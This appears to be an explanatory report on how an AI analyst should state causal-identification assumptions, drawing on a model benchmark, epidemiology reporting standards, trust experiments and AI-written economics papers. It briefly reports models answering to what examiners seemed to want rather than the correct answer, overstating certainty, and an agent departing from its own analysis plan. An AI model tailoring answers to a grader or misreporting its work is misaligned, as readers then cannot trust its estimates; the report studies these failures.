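| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 60.4% | 56.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 48.3% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.0% | 54.6% | 74.2% | 7.7% |
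| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 84.1% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 83.0% | 8.2% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 98.0% | 47.9% | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 67.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 89.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 48.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5% | 29.1% | 35.2% | 20.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost always right about when to abstain. Several other models answered nearly every ordinary question correctly on the realistic exam but abstained on only about half of the questions that had no answer. That exam had only about 16 such questions, so each is worth roughly 6 points and small gaps between models mean little. Safety filters blocked some of Claude Fable 5.1's answers on that exam, which lowered its scores.

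Models treated an unidentifiable effect as identifiable in 796 cases, and 502 of these came from scenes built around an instrument. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, which increases soil erosion, and an unrecorded property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is a valid instrument, but like the hospitals' prescribing habits, it doesn't identify the average effect on everyone. Seven models got this wrong in all three runs. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument identifies only the effect on compliers, then guessed that the examiners wanted the simpler answer because "the problem might not be that nuanced". Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear, although this wasn't in the story. That assumption might have been acceptable in a report that disclosed it to the reader.

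Models also abstained when they shouldn't have. A hidden confounder does not prevent identification if a measured intermediate step carries the treatment's whole effect and has no hidden confounders of its own. An analyst can then estimate the effect through that step, a method called front-door adjustment. The hard exam had 30 tasks of this kind. The average pass rate on them was 40.8%, and many models treated the hidden confounder as making identification impossible.

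Even when an effect was identifiable, the models understated their uncertainty. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time. Most misses came from intervals centred close to the truth but too narrow, and these intervals typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide. One scene had almost no overlap between treated and untreated units, but *CausalDS* still counts the effect as identifiable because the diagram identifies it. The true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs.

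These exams are easier than the hospital's question in one important way, because the story tells the model which variables matter and which ones nobody recorded, and models almost never misread the diagram. Nobody tells the hospital's assistant that frailty influenced prescribing. The grading is also stricter than a reader's would be, because a model would fail the question even if it gave correct bounds for an unidentifiable effect.

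### Choosing between an estimate, a range and abstention

The assistant should ask which assumptions people who know the setting, such as the doctors, would accept before it calculates what those assumptions imply. If it calculates first, it may keep adding assumptions until the range looks narrow enough to report. If the doctors accept an assumption that identifies the effect, the assistant should give a single estimate, name the assumption and show how much the estimate changes if the assumption fails. If they accept only weaker assumptions, it should give the range those imply, widened for sampling error. If that range doesn't rule out any of the answers that matter to the reader, the assistant should decline to estimate.

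Whether a range is informative enough depends on the decision. Suppose the hospital would buy the drug only if it saved at least 1 patient in 100. A range from −5 to −2 would settle the question, but −5 to 0 would not. The second range is still worth reporting because it rules out harm, but the assistant should say that it doesn't justify the purchase.

An assistant should decline to estimate when it can name a specific problem that is large enough to reverse the conclusion and that nobody can rule out. The possibility of a hidden confounder is not enough reason, because that possibility exists in every observational study and an assistant that declined because of it would never answer.

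A useful abstention also tells the reader what would settle the matter. At the hospital, nurses' notes may describe frailty even though the database doesn't. Reviewing the notes of 200 treated and 200 untreated patients would measure the frailty gap to within about 9 points, enough to tell a gap of 20 points from no gap at all. If other confounders might also be missing, a randomised trial with about 700 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point reduction in mortality. If the doctors cannot say how they chose whom to treat, the assistant could write:

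> We cannot estimate the drug's effect on mortality from these records. Mortality was 10% among treated patients and 15% among untreated patients, but doctors chose who got the drug, and the records do not show how frail each patient was. If doctors tended to withhold the drug from frail patients, and it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, it saves between 0 and 5 patients in 100, before allowing for sampling error. Without those assumptions, we cannot rule out a larger benefit or serious harm. Checking 400 patients' notes for signs of frailty would show whether frailty could explain the difference.

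## What epidemiology's reporting standards require

Medical research has written standards for reporting causal estimates, and an AI assistant can follow them as a human author would. Some list the assumptions an author must state, while others let the author decide which to state.

A reporting guideline lists what authors should tell their readers, usually as a numbered checklist that they submit with the paper. A bias tool is a set of questions that readers use to judge how far to trust a result. In world B, where the drug does nothing, the hospital's assistant could complete every item on a reporting guideline. It would state that the estimate assumes no unmeasured confounding and that the records don't include frailty, but the estimate of −5 points would still be wrong.

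### Writing the protocol of a trial nobody ran

In target trial emulation, the analyst writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then shows part by part how the existing data imitate it. Researchers have compared observational studies with trials since at least the 1950s, and Hernán and Robins turned the comparison into a template in 2016. For the hospital, it might look like this:

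| Part of the protocol | Target trial | Emulation with the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults admitted with the illness who have never taken the drug | The same, based on diagnosis codes and past prescriptions |
| Treatment strategies | Start the drug on the day of admission, or do not start it that day | The same, based on that day's prescriptions |
| Assignment | Random | Doctors chose, and the analyst adjusts for age, sex and blood pressure |
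| Follow-up | From assignment to death or day 30 | From admission to death or day 30 |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days | Death in hospital records or the death register |
| Causal contrast | Difference in risk between those assigned to each strategy | Difference in risk between those who did and did not start the drug |
| Identifying assumptions | Random assignment makes the groups comparable | The groups are comparable once age, sex and blood pressure are the same |
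| Analysis | Compare the risks | Compare the risks after adjustment |

The analyst can use the records to emulate most of this trial, but not random assignment. The analyst has to adjust for measured confounders instead, and the table shows where the study depends on unconfoundedness.

Writing the protocol also exposes timing errors. Suppose the hospital's doctors start the drug on the third day, choosing at random among the patients still alive, and the drug does nothing. If 56 of the 2,000 patients die before the third day, all 56 count as untreated. Everyone else has a 10% risk of death, so 100 of the 1,000 treated patients die, as do 94 of the other 944. The untreated group then has 150 deaths among 1,000 patients, and the results match the hospital's original table even though there is no hidden confounder.

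Epidemiologists call the first two days *immortal time*, because nobody who died during that time could have joined the treated group. In a trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide. If the analyst starts following both groups on the third day, the false benefit disappears. The risks are then 100/1,000 and 94/944, both about 10%.

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which immortal time had a similar effect. An analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. When the researchers emulated a trial with the same data, the ratio was 1.12, with an interval (0.96 to 1.28) compatible with the real trial's result.

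Another common error is to include people who were already taking the treatment when follow-up began. In one study, women on hormone therapy appeared to have a lower risk of heart disease than other women, but women who had developed heart disease soon after starting the therapy were less likely to be in the study. When other researchers used the same data to compare women who started the therapy with women who did not, they found a higher risk among those who started, as a randomised trial had.

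On the first day, an analyst can't tell apart some treatments, such as surgery within six months of diagnosis and no surgery. The analyst can then copy each patient's record into both groups and stop following a copy once the patient's treatment no longer fits its group. Patients who leave a group may differ from those who stay, so the analyst reweights the remaining copies. This weighting relies on the further assumption that the measured variables account for why patients left.

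Emulations agree moderately well with real trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 pairs of results. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial's design closely. In 79% of all pairs, the difference between the two results was within the range expected by chance. These emulations had a published trial to copy, so the figures may be too optimistic for questions that no trial has addressed.

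### The 21 items of TARGET

*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, September 2025) sets out the TARGET statement, the reporting guideline for these studies. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues developed the guideline from a review of earlier studies, a survey and meeting of experts, and a pilot with 108 people.

Item 1 covers the abstract, where authors identify the study as observational, name the data sources and summarise the key assumptions. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial", because readers might think the study was randomised. Items 2 to 4 cover the background, the causal question and the reason for emulating a trial. Item 5 covers the data, including why they were originally collected.

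Items 6 and 7 appear side by side, as in the hospital's table. Item 6 covers the protocol of the target trial and item 7 covers its emulation, each in the same eight parts. In the part on causal contrasts, authors must "describe the causal contrasts of interest, including effect measures". The hospital's assistant would have to say whether −5 points is the effect of starting the drug or of completing the full course.

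The next part of item 7 matters most for identification: "For each causal estimand, describe assumptions made to identify it". These include assumptions about confounding at the start of follow-up, and authors should justify the variables they adjusted for. Authors should also describe "any additional analyses conducted to assess the sensitivity of the results" to the assumptions and to other choices.

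Items 8 to 14 cover the results: how many people were eligible, their characteristics, the length of follow-up, missing data, outcomes, effect estimates and additional analyses. Item 14 requires the results of all the sensitivity analyses, so authors cannot run several and report only the reassuring ones. In item 15, authors interpret the estimate in light of its precision and the identifying assumptions. Item 16 covers limitations, including "the plausibility of assumptions", so authors who name an assumption in the methods must also discuss how plausible it is. Items 17 to 21 cover ethical approval, registration, access to data and code, funding and conflicts of interest.

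TARGET still leaves gaps. Confounding is the only threat to identification that the checklist itself names. Positivity and well-defined treatments appear only in the glossary, as examples of identifying assumptions. An assistant could therefore appear to answer item 7 without mentioning that no patient with kidney failure ever received the drug. Cashin and colleagues also did not design TARGET for studies that use instrumental variables.

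### How the other standards compare

STROBE, published in 2007, is the general guideline for observational studies in epidemiology. None of its 22 items requires authors to define an estimand or list identification assumptions, but authors do have to say which confounders they adjusted for and why. They should also discuss "both direction and magnitude of any potential bias", which is more specific than TARGET's item on limitations.

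STROBE-MR adapts STROBE to Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. *Causal inference in health and disease* describes it as a 20-point checklist published in 2021. Authors must state the relevance, independence and exclusion assumptions explicitly. They should also report how they assessed or justified each assumption, according to *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)*, which explains the checklist items.

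The hospital's instrument is not genetic, so STROBE-MR does not apply to it directly. Sonja Swanson and Miguel Hernán's 2013 reporting guideline for instruments adds a fourth assumption, such as monotonicity. Walker and colleagues provide a checklist for readers that includes whether a paper describes its estimand and how the estimand relates to clinical practice.

ICH E9(R1) is a 2019 addendum to international guidance on the statistics of clinical trials. It mainly concerns randomised trials, but its principles also apply to observational studies. It defines an estimand by the treatments, the population, the outcome, the summary measure and the handling of intercurrent events. Intercurrent events occur after treatment starts and affect the outcome or its meaning. If some of the hospital's untreated patients received the drug a week later, the assistant would have to say whether the estimand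 includes the effect of those later doses.

The addendum also distinguishes sensitivity analyses, which keep the estimand and change the assumptions, from supplementary analyses, which may change the estimand. Dropping patients with extreme propensity scores is therefore a supplementary analysis if it changes which patients the estimate covers. An assistant that reports a similar estimate after dropping them has not shown that its original estimate is robust.

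ROBINS-I is a tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies of treatments. Hansford, Cashin and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the TrAnsparent ReportinG of observational studies Emulating a Target trial*, note that ROBINS-I, too, is based on the target trial framework. An assessor judges seven sources of bias: confounding, selection of participants, classification of treatments, departures from the intended treatments, missing data, measurement of outcomes and selective reporting. The overall rating is as bad as the worst of the seven ratings. Before reading the studies, assessors list the confounders that matter for the question. An assessor who listed frailty could rate the hospital's study at serious risk of bias for omitting it, even if the assistant reported the omission openly.

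| Standard | Who completes it | Assumptions the author has to state |
|---|---|---|
| STROBE | Author | None by name, but the author must explain the choice of confounders and discuss possible bias |
| STROBE-MR | Author | Relevance, independence and exclusion, plus any needed for additional analyses |
| TARGET | Author | No unmeasured confounding, plus any others the estimand needs, with positivity named only in the glossary |
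| ICH E9(R1) | Trial sponsor | Those behind the method of estimation, including how it treats missing data |
| ROBINS-I | Assessor | None, because the assessor judges the study |

None of the three reporting guidelines names parallel trends, so an assistant that uses difference-in-differences has to add that assumption itself.

### How often authors comply

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from papers published before TARGET. In *Characteristics of non-randomised studies of drug treatments*, Yaacoub, Porcher and colleagues examined 200 studies published in the summer of 2022 and found at least one possible design-related bias in 70% of them. Immortal time was the most common, affecting 42% of studies, while 32% chose participants using information from after treatment began. Some studies had both problems. The sample excluded studies that had no comparison group or ignored confounding,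 so drug research as a whole probably did worse.

Of these studies, 88% reported the confounding factors, but only 11% defined the effect by reporting a causal contrast. Only 2% reported all six elements that Yaacoub and colleagues considered essential. An assistant that learned from these papers might well adjust for a long list of variables without saying what effect it was estimating.

Authors who explicitly set out to emulate a trial did better. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (Hansford, Cashin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 such studies.

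| What the study reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The variables it adjusted for | 94% |
| That the groups were assumed comparable given those variables | 79% |
| A causal contrast | 73% |
| Every part of the emulation | 58% |
| How the authors chose the variables | 39% |
| Possible unmeasured confounders | 37% |
| The positivity assumption | 14% |
| The consistency assumption | 7% |

Most of these authors stated that they assumed no unmeasured confounding, but fewer than half as many named a confounder they might have missed.

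Two-thirds of the studies included a sensitivity analysis, but many of these analyses could not have revealed a missing confounder. The most common kind, used in 42 of 131 studies, changed the method of adjustment, for example from regression to weighting. At the hospital, both methods would leave out frailty. Only 23 of the studies used a negative control and only 15 used an E-value, though either would address the problem more directly.

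### How often instrument studies discuss exclusion

Studies like the hospital's, which use a provider's preference as an instrument, rarely report all their main assumptions. *Preference-based instrumental variables in health research rely on important and underreported assumptions* (Widding-Havneraas, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 185 such studies and found that only 12% reported all four. Studies addressed relevance most often, then independence, then exclusion, and few mentioned monotonicity or its alternative. The scoring was lenient, because a study received credit for independence just for including other variables in the analysis.

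Reviews of Mendelian randomisation studies differ on how often authors discuss the exclusion assumption. In *Estimating the causal effect of cardiometabolic conditions on socioeconomic and healthcare outcomes*, 14 of 16 studies (88%) stated it explicitly. *Investigating the transparency of reporting in two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization studies* reports that 89% of 87 studies gave enough detail to assess exclusion, but only 31% gave enough to assess independence. *Reporting methodological issues of the mendelian randomization studies* found that 40% of 97 studies gave no information on either assumption. The reviews covered different samples and used different standards, so no single figure describes the field.

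Gibson, Spiga and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting and methodological quality of studies that use Mendelian randomisation*, applied a stricter standard to 116 papers. Only 13% stated all three core assumptions completely and correctly, and 35% stated them incorrectly. Yet 98% reported a sensitivity analysis, so many papers reported tests of assumptions they had not properly stated, and readers could see that a result passed a test without knowing what the test was supposed to show.

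A frequent mistake was to define independence as the instrument being unrelated to confounders of the treatment and outcome. Gibson and colleagues say independence requires that the instrument and the outcome share no common cause. They argue that the usual wording repeats part of the exclusion restriction and misses other problems, such as ancestry that affects both a person's genes and their health.

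*Kidney-compartment genomic prioritization across diabetic and population kidney traits* (2026) uses the same wording but is otherwise candid. It states that independence and exclusion "could not be verified" from the data, lists the checks the researchers ran, and adds that none of them establishes the assumptions. An assistant could be equally candid but should correct the definition.

Authors can state their assumptions and still misinterpret the estimate. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, reviewed 309 studies from leading journals in economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Researchers often estimated the effect on compliers but interpreted it as the effect they had asked about. The hospital's assistant would make this error if it estimated −5 points for the compliers, the 40% of patients whose treatment depends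 on the hospital, then recommended the drug for everyone.

### Whether checklists produce boilerplate

One objection to checklists is that authors can fill in every box without thinking about the assumptions. An example is *Clinical Impact of NOTCH3 Variant Location After First Stroke in CADASIL* (Aguilhon, Chabriat and colleagues, 2026), which followed TARGET in comparing stroke patients with inherited mutations in different parts of one gene. Its table lists the assignment procedure as "Randomized" for both the target trial and the observational data, although no one randomised these patients. Under positivity, the table gives a matching method but not whether patients of every kind occurred in both groups. The stated estimand is the effect among patients with one type of mutation, but the matched analysis kept only 116 of those 210 patients.

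A single paper cannot show how common such answers are, but the completed table lets a reader find the mistake in seconds, because the guideline put the claim about assignment in a predictable place.

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is mixed. In the review of 200 emulation studies, the 43 that followed a guideline reported the emulation no better than the others. Most of the 43 used STROBE, which does not cover the target trial, so this was not a fair test of a specialised guideline. Gibson and colleagues also found no clear link between following a guideline and more complete reporting, but most of the papers they reviewed predated STROBE-MR.

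Other fields offer better evidence. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues compared journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials. Reporting was more complete on 25 measures in the endorsing journals, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals that endorse a guideline may also be more careful in other ways. In a randomised test with 1,689 manuscripts on animal research, Hair and colleagues (2019) required only some authors to submit a completed checklist. No paper in either group fully complied with the animal-research guideline.

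These results suggest that collecting checklists does little unless somebody compares the answers with the paper. *PLOS Medicine* plans to do this for TARGET. In *Raising the bar for causal inference*, Lumbard (2025) announced that the journal would require emulation studies to follow the guideline after six months, a period that ended in April 2026. Reviewers will judge compliance, and editors may reject papers that leave out essential elements. No published study yet appears to show whether TARGET has improved reporting.

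More specific questions may also discourage boilerplate. *Instrumental variables in real‐world clinical studies of dementia and neurodegenerative disease* scores studies on a five-point scale. A study earns one point for supporting relevance. Exclusion and independence are each worth two points, one for an argument based on subject knowledge and one for a falsification test. To earn both exclusion points, the hospital's assistant would have to run a falsification test and explain why hospitals that favour the drug do not provide better care in other ways.

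### What an AI assistant can fill in

*Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) lists the extra work for researchers among the common barriers to using reporting guidelines. An AI assistant can do most of this work, but it can also produce a plausible answer for every item in a guideline, including items it has no basis for answering.

The assistant can complete many TARGET items from its code and logs. These include the statistical models and software, the number of patients at each stage, missing data, the estimates, and the database codes that define eligibility, treatment and outcomes. It can also list every sensitivity analysis it ran, whereas human authors may omit some. It should take these details from the code it ran rather than from its plan, because the agent that reanalysed the Moorfields eye data sometimes departed from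 its plan.

Logs can also show whether the assistant wrote the target trial's protocol before it saw the results. Analysts usually revise the protocol to fit the available data, which is legitimate before they estimate the effect. If the assistant changed the eligibility rules after seeing an unwelcome estimate, the reader should know.

Other items, such as ethical approval, funding and conflicts of interest, need facts from the people responsible for the study. The assistant should ask for these facts and mark an item as unanswered if nobody replies.

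The hardest items are the justification of the adjustment variables and the plausibility of the assumptions. The assistant can propose answers from medical literature, but it needs someone who knows how the hospital's doctors chose whom to treat. As in ROBINS-I, it could list the important confounders before looking at the columns in the dataset. Suppose it lists age, sex, blood pressure and frailty, and a doctor confirms that all four influenced prescribing. Comparing this list with the columns would show that frailty is missing from the dataset, which the assistant might never notice if it started from the columns.

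### Whether any guidance covers AI analysts

None of the five standards was written for analyses done by AI. The closest provision in TARGET is a remark that reporting the software's name, version and packages is useful for reproducing an analysis. Authors could mention the AI model there, but no item requires them to report the model's instructions or the decisions it made. Guidelines such as CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD+AI cover AI as the treatment or prediction tool under study, not as the analyst.

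Regulators have come somewhat closer. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the European Medicines Agency endorse the target trial framework, as Hansford, McAuley and Cashin note. In 2024, NICE also published a position statement on AI in the evidence that companies submit to it, including analyses of real-world data. Under that statement, companies should declare and justify their use of AI and keep a capable person involved. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company defines the model's purpose and shows that its output is credible enough for it.

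Neither document has a checklist of identification assumptions for AI-produced estimates, and as of late 2026 no reporting guideline appears to have one. A hospital that uses an AI assistant can still require the assistant to complete TARGET, or the guideline for instruments where that fits better. The hospital should also ask for the model's name, version and full instructions, and the name of the person who checked each assumption.

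## How to word and place the statement

A doctor who reads that a drug saves 5 patients in 100 may start prescribing it, and a health official may decide to pay for it. The assistant should word and place its statement so that these readers can judge how much to rely on the number. Several experiments measure how people respond to expressions of uncertainty, but none tested a statement of an identification assumption, so applying their results to the hospital case takes some inference.

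### Ranges, vague words and trust

Researchers often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people, who read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average ratings.

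| What people read | Uncertainty of the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range lowered it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, trust in the number followed the same pattern, but the vague sentence no longer reduced trust in the source.

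In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range, or replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot", made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide or narrow.

Other research is mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people reported trusting scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. It also reports that adding a word like "estimated" or "around" had no effect on trust, so a single cautious word probably won't warn readers.

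Readers' tolerance of ranges has a drawback in the hospital case. If readers trust a number with a range about as much as one without, the confidence interval will do little to warn them that frailty might explain the whole result. They may even assume that the interval, which reflects only sampling error, covers everything that could be wrong.

### Hedged and confident answers from AI

People respond strongly to how confident a language model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer depending on the phrase that introduced it.

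| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every share is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the difference between the first and last phrases is far too large for the small sample to matter. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), earlier research found that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers.

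The effect can be much smaller in other settings. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system whose certainty was sometimes high and sometimes lower. They were more confident in their decisions when its certainty was higher, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

Hedges help most when they appear only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added hedges only to the 36 AI messages they knew were wrong. People accepted 34% of those messages with hedges and 59% without them. Acceptance of correct messages fell only from 79% to 74%.

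The benefit was much less clear when the model chose where to hedge. It flagged 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on the wrong messages it flagged and by about 18 points on all correct messages. Neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether the model's hedges helped.

The hospital's assistant is in a harder position than those researchers because it can't determine from its data whether the estimate is wrong. It can't place a hedge accurately, but it can tell a doctor which fact would make the estimate wrong, and the doctor may know that fact.

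A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" would not make clear which claim is in doubt. For example, the assistant can be certain that 10% of treated patients and 15% of untreated patients died, but unsure whether the drug caused the difference. It should then express doubt only about the causal claim.

### A trial of limitations sections

Most papers put their caveats in a separate passage on limitations. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2013 randomised trial of whether such a passage changes readers' minds. The researchers took 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment and wrote two versions of each, one with a limitations section and one without. Each of 300 clinicians then read one abstract and rated their confidence in its results from 0 to 10.

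Readers' average confidence was 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without it. The difference of 0.2 had a 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.7, so the section probably did not lower confidence by one point, the effect the trial was designed to detect. The section also made no significant difference to how strongly readers believed the conclusion, expected the treatment to help patients, or thought the results could influence their practice.

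These readers were unusually expert. About three-quarters had more than ten years of clinical experience, and about half had worked on a systematic review. Many may therefore have suspected the problems without the section, and their confidence was fairly low even without it.

The added text was also easy to disregard. It was at most two sentences long and named general weaknesses, such as small samples or unblinded studies, without indicating how much they might change the result. In the published example, the section comes immediately before a conclusion, which the researchers left unchanged, that the treatment "significantly" increases the response to chemotherapy. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that a general caveat beside an unqualified conclusion has much effect, but it provides little evidence about a specific condition built into the conclusion.

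Many readers never reach a paper's limitations section. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a reporting guideline, notes that most people who search the medical database PubMed look only at titles, and that only half of searches lead to a click on any content. Others now read AI summaries. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) invites busy readers to paste his essay into an AI and ask for a summary. A summary of the hospital's report might keep the 5 points and drop a caveat that came ten pages later.

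### From the evidence to the wording

The assistant should put the most important assumption in the same sentence as the estimate. A reader who sees only the abstract will then see both, and anyone who quotes the full sentence will include the assumption.

The statement should name the specific threat. In the hospital example, the threat is that doctors may have withheld the drug from frail patients. A doctor can compare that with what happens on the ward. In the trust experiments, a vague warning made people doubt the number but gave them no way to decide how much.

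The assistant should state the consequence of a violated assumption in the units of the outcome, such as lives saved per 100 patients. Readers in the second trust experiment distinguished little between wide and narrow ranges, so the assistant should also explain what a violation would mean for the decision, in words that need no further context, such as "the drug would save nobody."

Finally, the assistant should rank the assumptions by how much the answer would change if each one failed by a plausible amount. If it hedges everything equally, readers may discount the reliable parts of the report as much as the doubtful ones. This recommendation has the weakest support of the four, because it rests mainly on this reasoning and an experiment with inconclusive results.

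### Two versions for the hospital

Suppose the hospital also lost track of five treated patients who moved to other hospitals, and the assistant counted them as survivors. An assistant that imitates published papers might write:

> After adjustment for age, sex and blood pressure, the drug was associated with a significant 33% reduction in mortality (risk ratio 0.67, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.85). Results were robust across multiple specifications, and the E-value of 2.37 suggests moderate robustness to unmeasured confounding. These findings indicate that wider use of the drug could save lives. As with all observational studies, residual confounding cannot be ruled out. Other limitations include the single-centre design, incomplete follow-up, possible coding errors and limited generalisability. Further research is warranted.

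This version is fluent, and most of its sentences would pass in a medical journal. A more useful one would be:

> If treated and untreated patients were equally frail on arrival, the drug saves about 5 patients in 100 (95% interval 2 to 8, allowing only for chance). The records do not show frailty, and doctors may have withheld the drug from frail patients. If 40% of untreated patients were frail but only 20% of treated ones, and frail patients died six times as often as others, the drug saves nobody. Checking 400 patients' notes would show whether the groups differed that much. The estimate of 5 in 100 covers 2,000 patients without kidney failure. Doctors here never give the drug to patients with kidney failure, so we cannot tell whether it would help or harm them. We counted five treated patients who moved to other hospitals as survivors. Even if all five died, the drug would save 4.5 patients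 in 100, given equal frailty.

The fluent version uses an association to argue for wider use without stating the assumption that the groups were equally frail. A reader who accepts the argument also accepts that assumption without seeing it. The second version states the assumption before the number.

The second version replaces "residual confounding cannot be ruled out" with a specific confounder (frailty), the direction of the bias, and a description of a gap large enough to remove the benefit. A doctor who has worked on the ward can say whether a gap of that size is likely.

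The two reassurances in the fluent version are also misleading. Every specification left out frailty, and a reader can't tell from "moderate robustness" that frailty could be strong enough to explain the result.

A 33% reduction sounds larger than 5 patients in 100, though both describe the same data. Readers also can't tell from the relative figure alone how many patients the hospital would have to treat to save one life, which is 20 if the second version's assumption holds.

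Readers usually take "limited generalisability" to be about other hospitals, so the phrase hides the fact that 200 patients in this hospital had no chance of receiving the drug. "Incomplete follow-up" sounds as serious as confounding, but the five missing patients could change the estimate by only half a point. The second version starts with the threat that could erase the benefit and ends with the smallest threat.

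The fluent version ends with a call for further research, whereas the second tells the hospital which records to check.

Some users want only the number. For them, the assistant could write:

> The drug saves about 5 patients in 100 if treated and untreated patients were equally frail, but it may save none if doctors withheld it from frail patients.

This sentence leaves out the interval, the five missing patients and the patients with kidney failure. The assistant should mention the patients with kidney failure if the user might apply the number to such patients. If the number is going into a spreadsheet, the condition can go in the column heading, as in "Lives saved per 100, assuming equal frailty". People often copy a cell without the notes below the table, but they usually need the heading to know what the number means.

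### Furman's paper on data centres

In August 2026, Furman built Paperwright, a system in which Claude writes economics papers with almost no human help. A person types a topic, and Claude chooses a question, gathers data, writes and time-stamps an analysis plan, runs the analysis, drafts the paper and sends it through simulated peer review. In the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), Furman says he typed one sentence about Britain's minimum wage, then taught a class and had lunch while the system worked. The paper was ready in three hours. His host, Scott Wallsten, asks how policymakers can decide which studies to believe if every side in a debate can produce competent-looking ones overnight.

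One of the papers uses difference-in-differences to test whether a county's first data centre raises electricity prices, comparing counties that got a data centre with counties that did not yet have one. According to Furman's summary in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, the paper finds "no detectable change" in household prices over the following six years. The estimate is −0.4 log points, or about −0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7. A "robust set" rules out effects outside roughly −5 to +4.5 log points.

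The summary's one strength is that it puts the wide range right beside the estimate. The standard error alone would give a 95% interval of about −1.8 to +1.0, and the robust set is about three and a half times as wide. A reader who saw only the estimate and its standard error would wrongly conclude that the study had ruled out a 3% rise.

However, readers can't tell from the summary what the set is robust to. If the set allows for some departure from parallel trends, as Rambachan and Roth's intervals do, readers need to know how large a departure it allows before they accept that it rules out larger effects.

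The summary doesn't state the parallel trends assumption, that prices in counties with a data centre would otherwise have moved as they did in the comparison counties, or mention anything that might make it false. A human-written study of a similar question, from the electricity industry research institute EPRI (2026), names a threat just before its main finding. Data centres may choose places with low prices, which could hide a price increase that they cause. The study tries to control for this and finds that data centres lowered average rates modestly between 2015 and 2024.

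For difference-in-differences, the threat to state is instead that companies chose counties where prices were about to fall relative to prices in other counties, because low prices alone would not bias the estimate.

The summary's last sentence mentions two "open items" left after the simulated peer review. One is the lack of a main result calculated by utility instead of by county, which could matter a great deal because Claude built the county prices from utilities' records. If one utility serves two counties and spreads the cost of a new data centre over both, prices rise in both and the comparison misses the increase. Only a reader who already knows how utilities set prices would recognise this problem from the phrase "utility-unit headline".

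Furman's prompt asked for the result in dollars on a household bill, but the summary gives log points. For a household paying $150 a month, the robust set runs from about $7 less to about $7 more. A better summary might read:

> A county's first data centre lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4% over six years, if prices there would otherwise have moved as they did in counties without one. If companies chose counties where prices would have fallen by 3% compared with the others anyway, data centres raised prices by about 2.6%, or about $4 a month on a $150 bill. The estimate would also miss any increase that a utility spread equally over both groups of counties.

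Claude wrote more openly about a failed test in another Paperwright paper, on who buys US government debt. Claude explained in the summary that the planned test relied on surprises in the Treasury's announcements, but there were almost none because the Treasury signals its plans in advance. That problem shows up in the data, whereas a violation of parallel trends might not.

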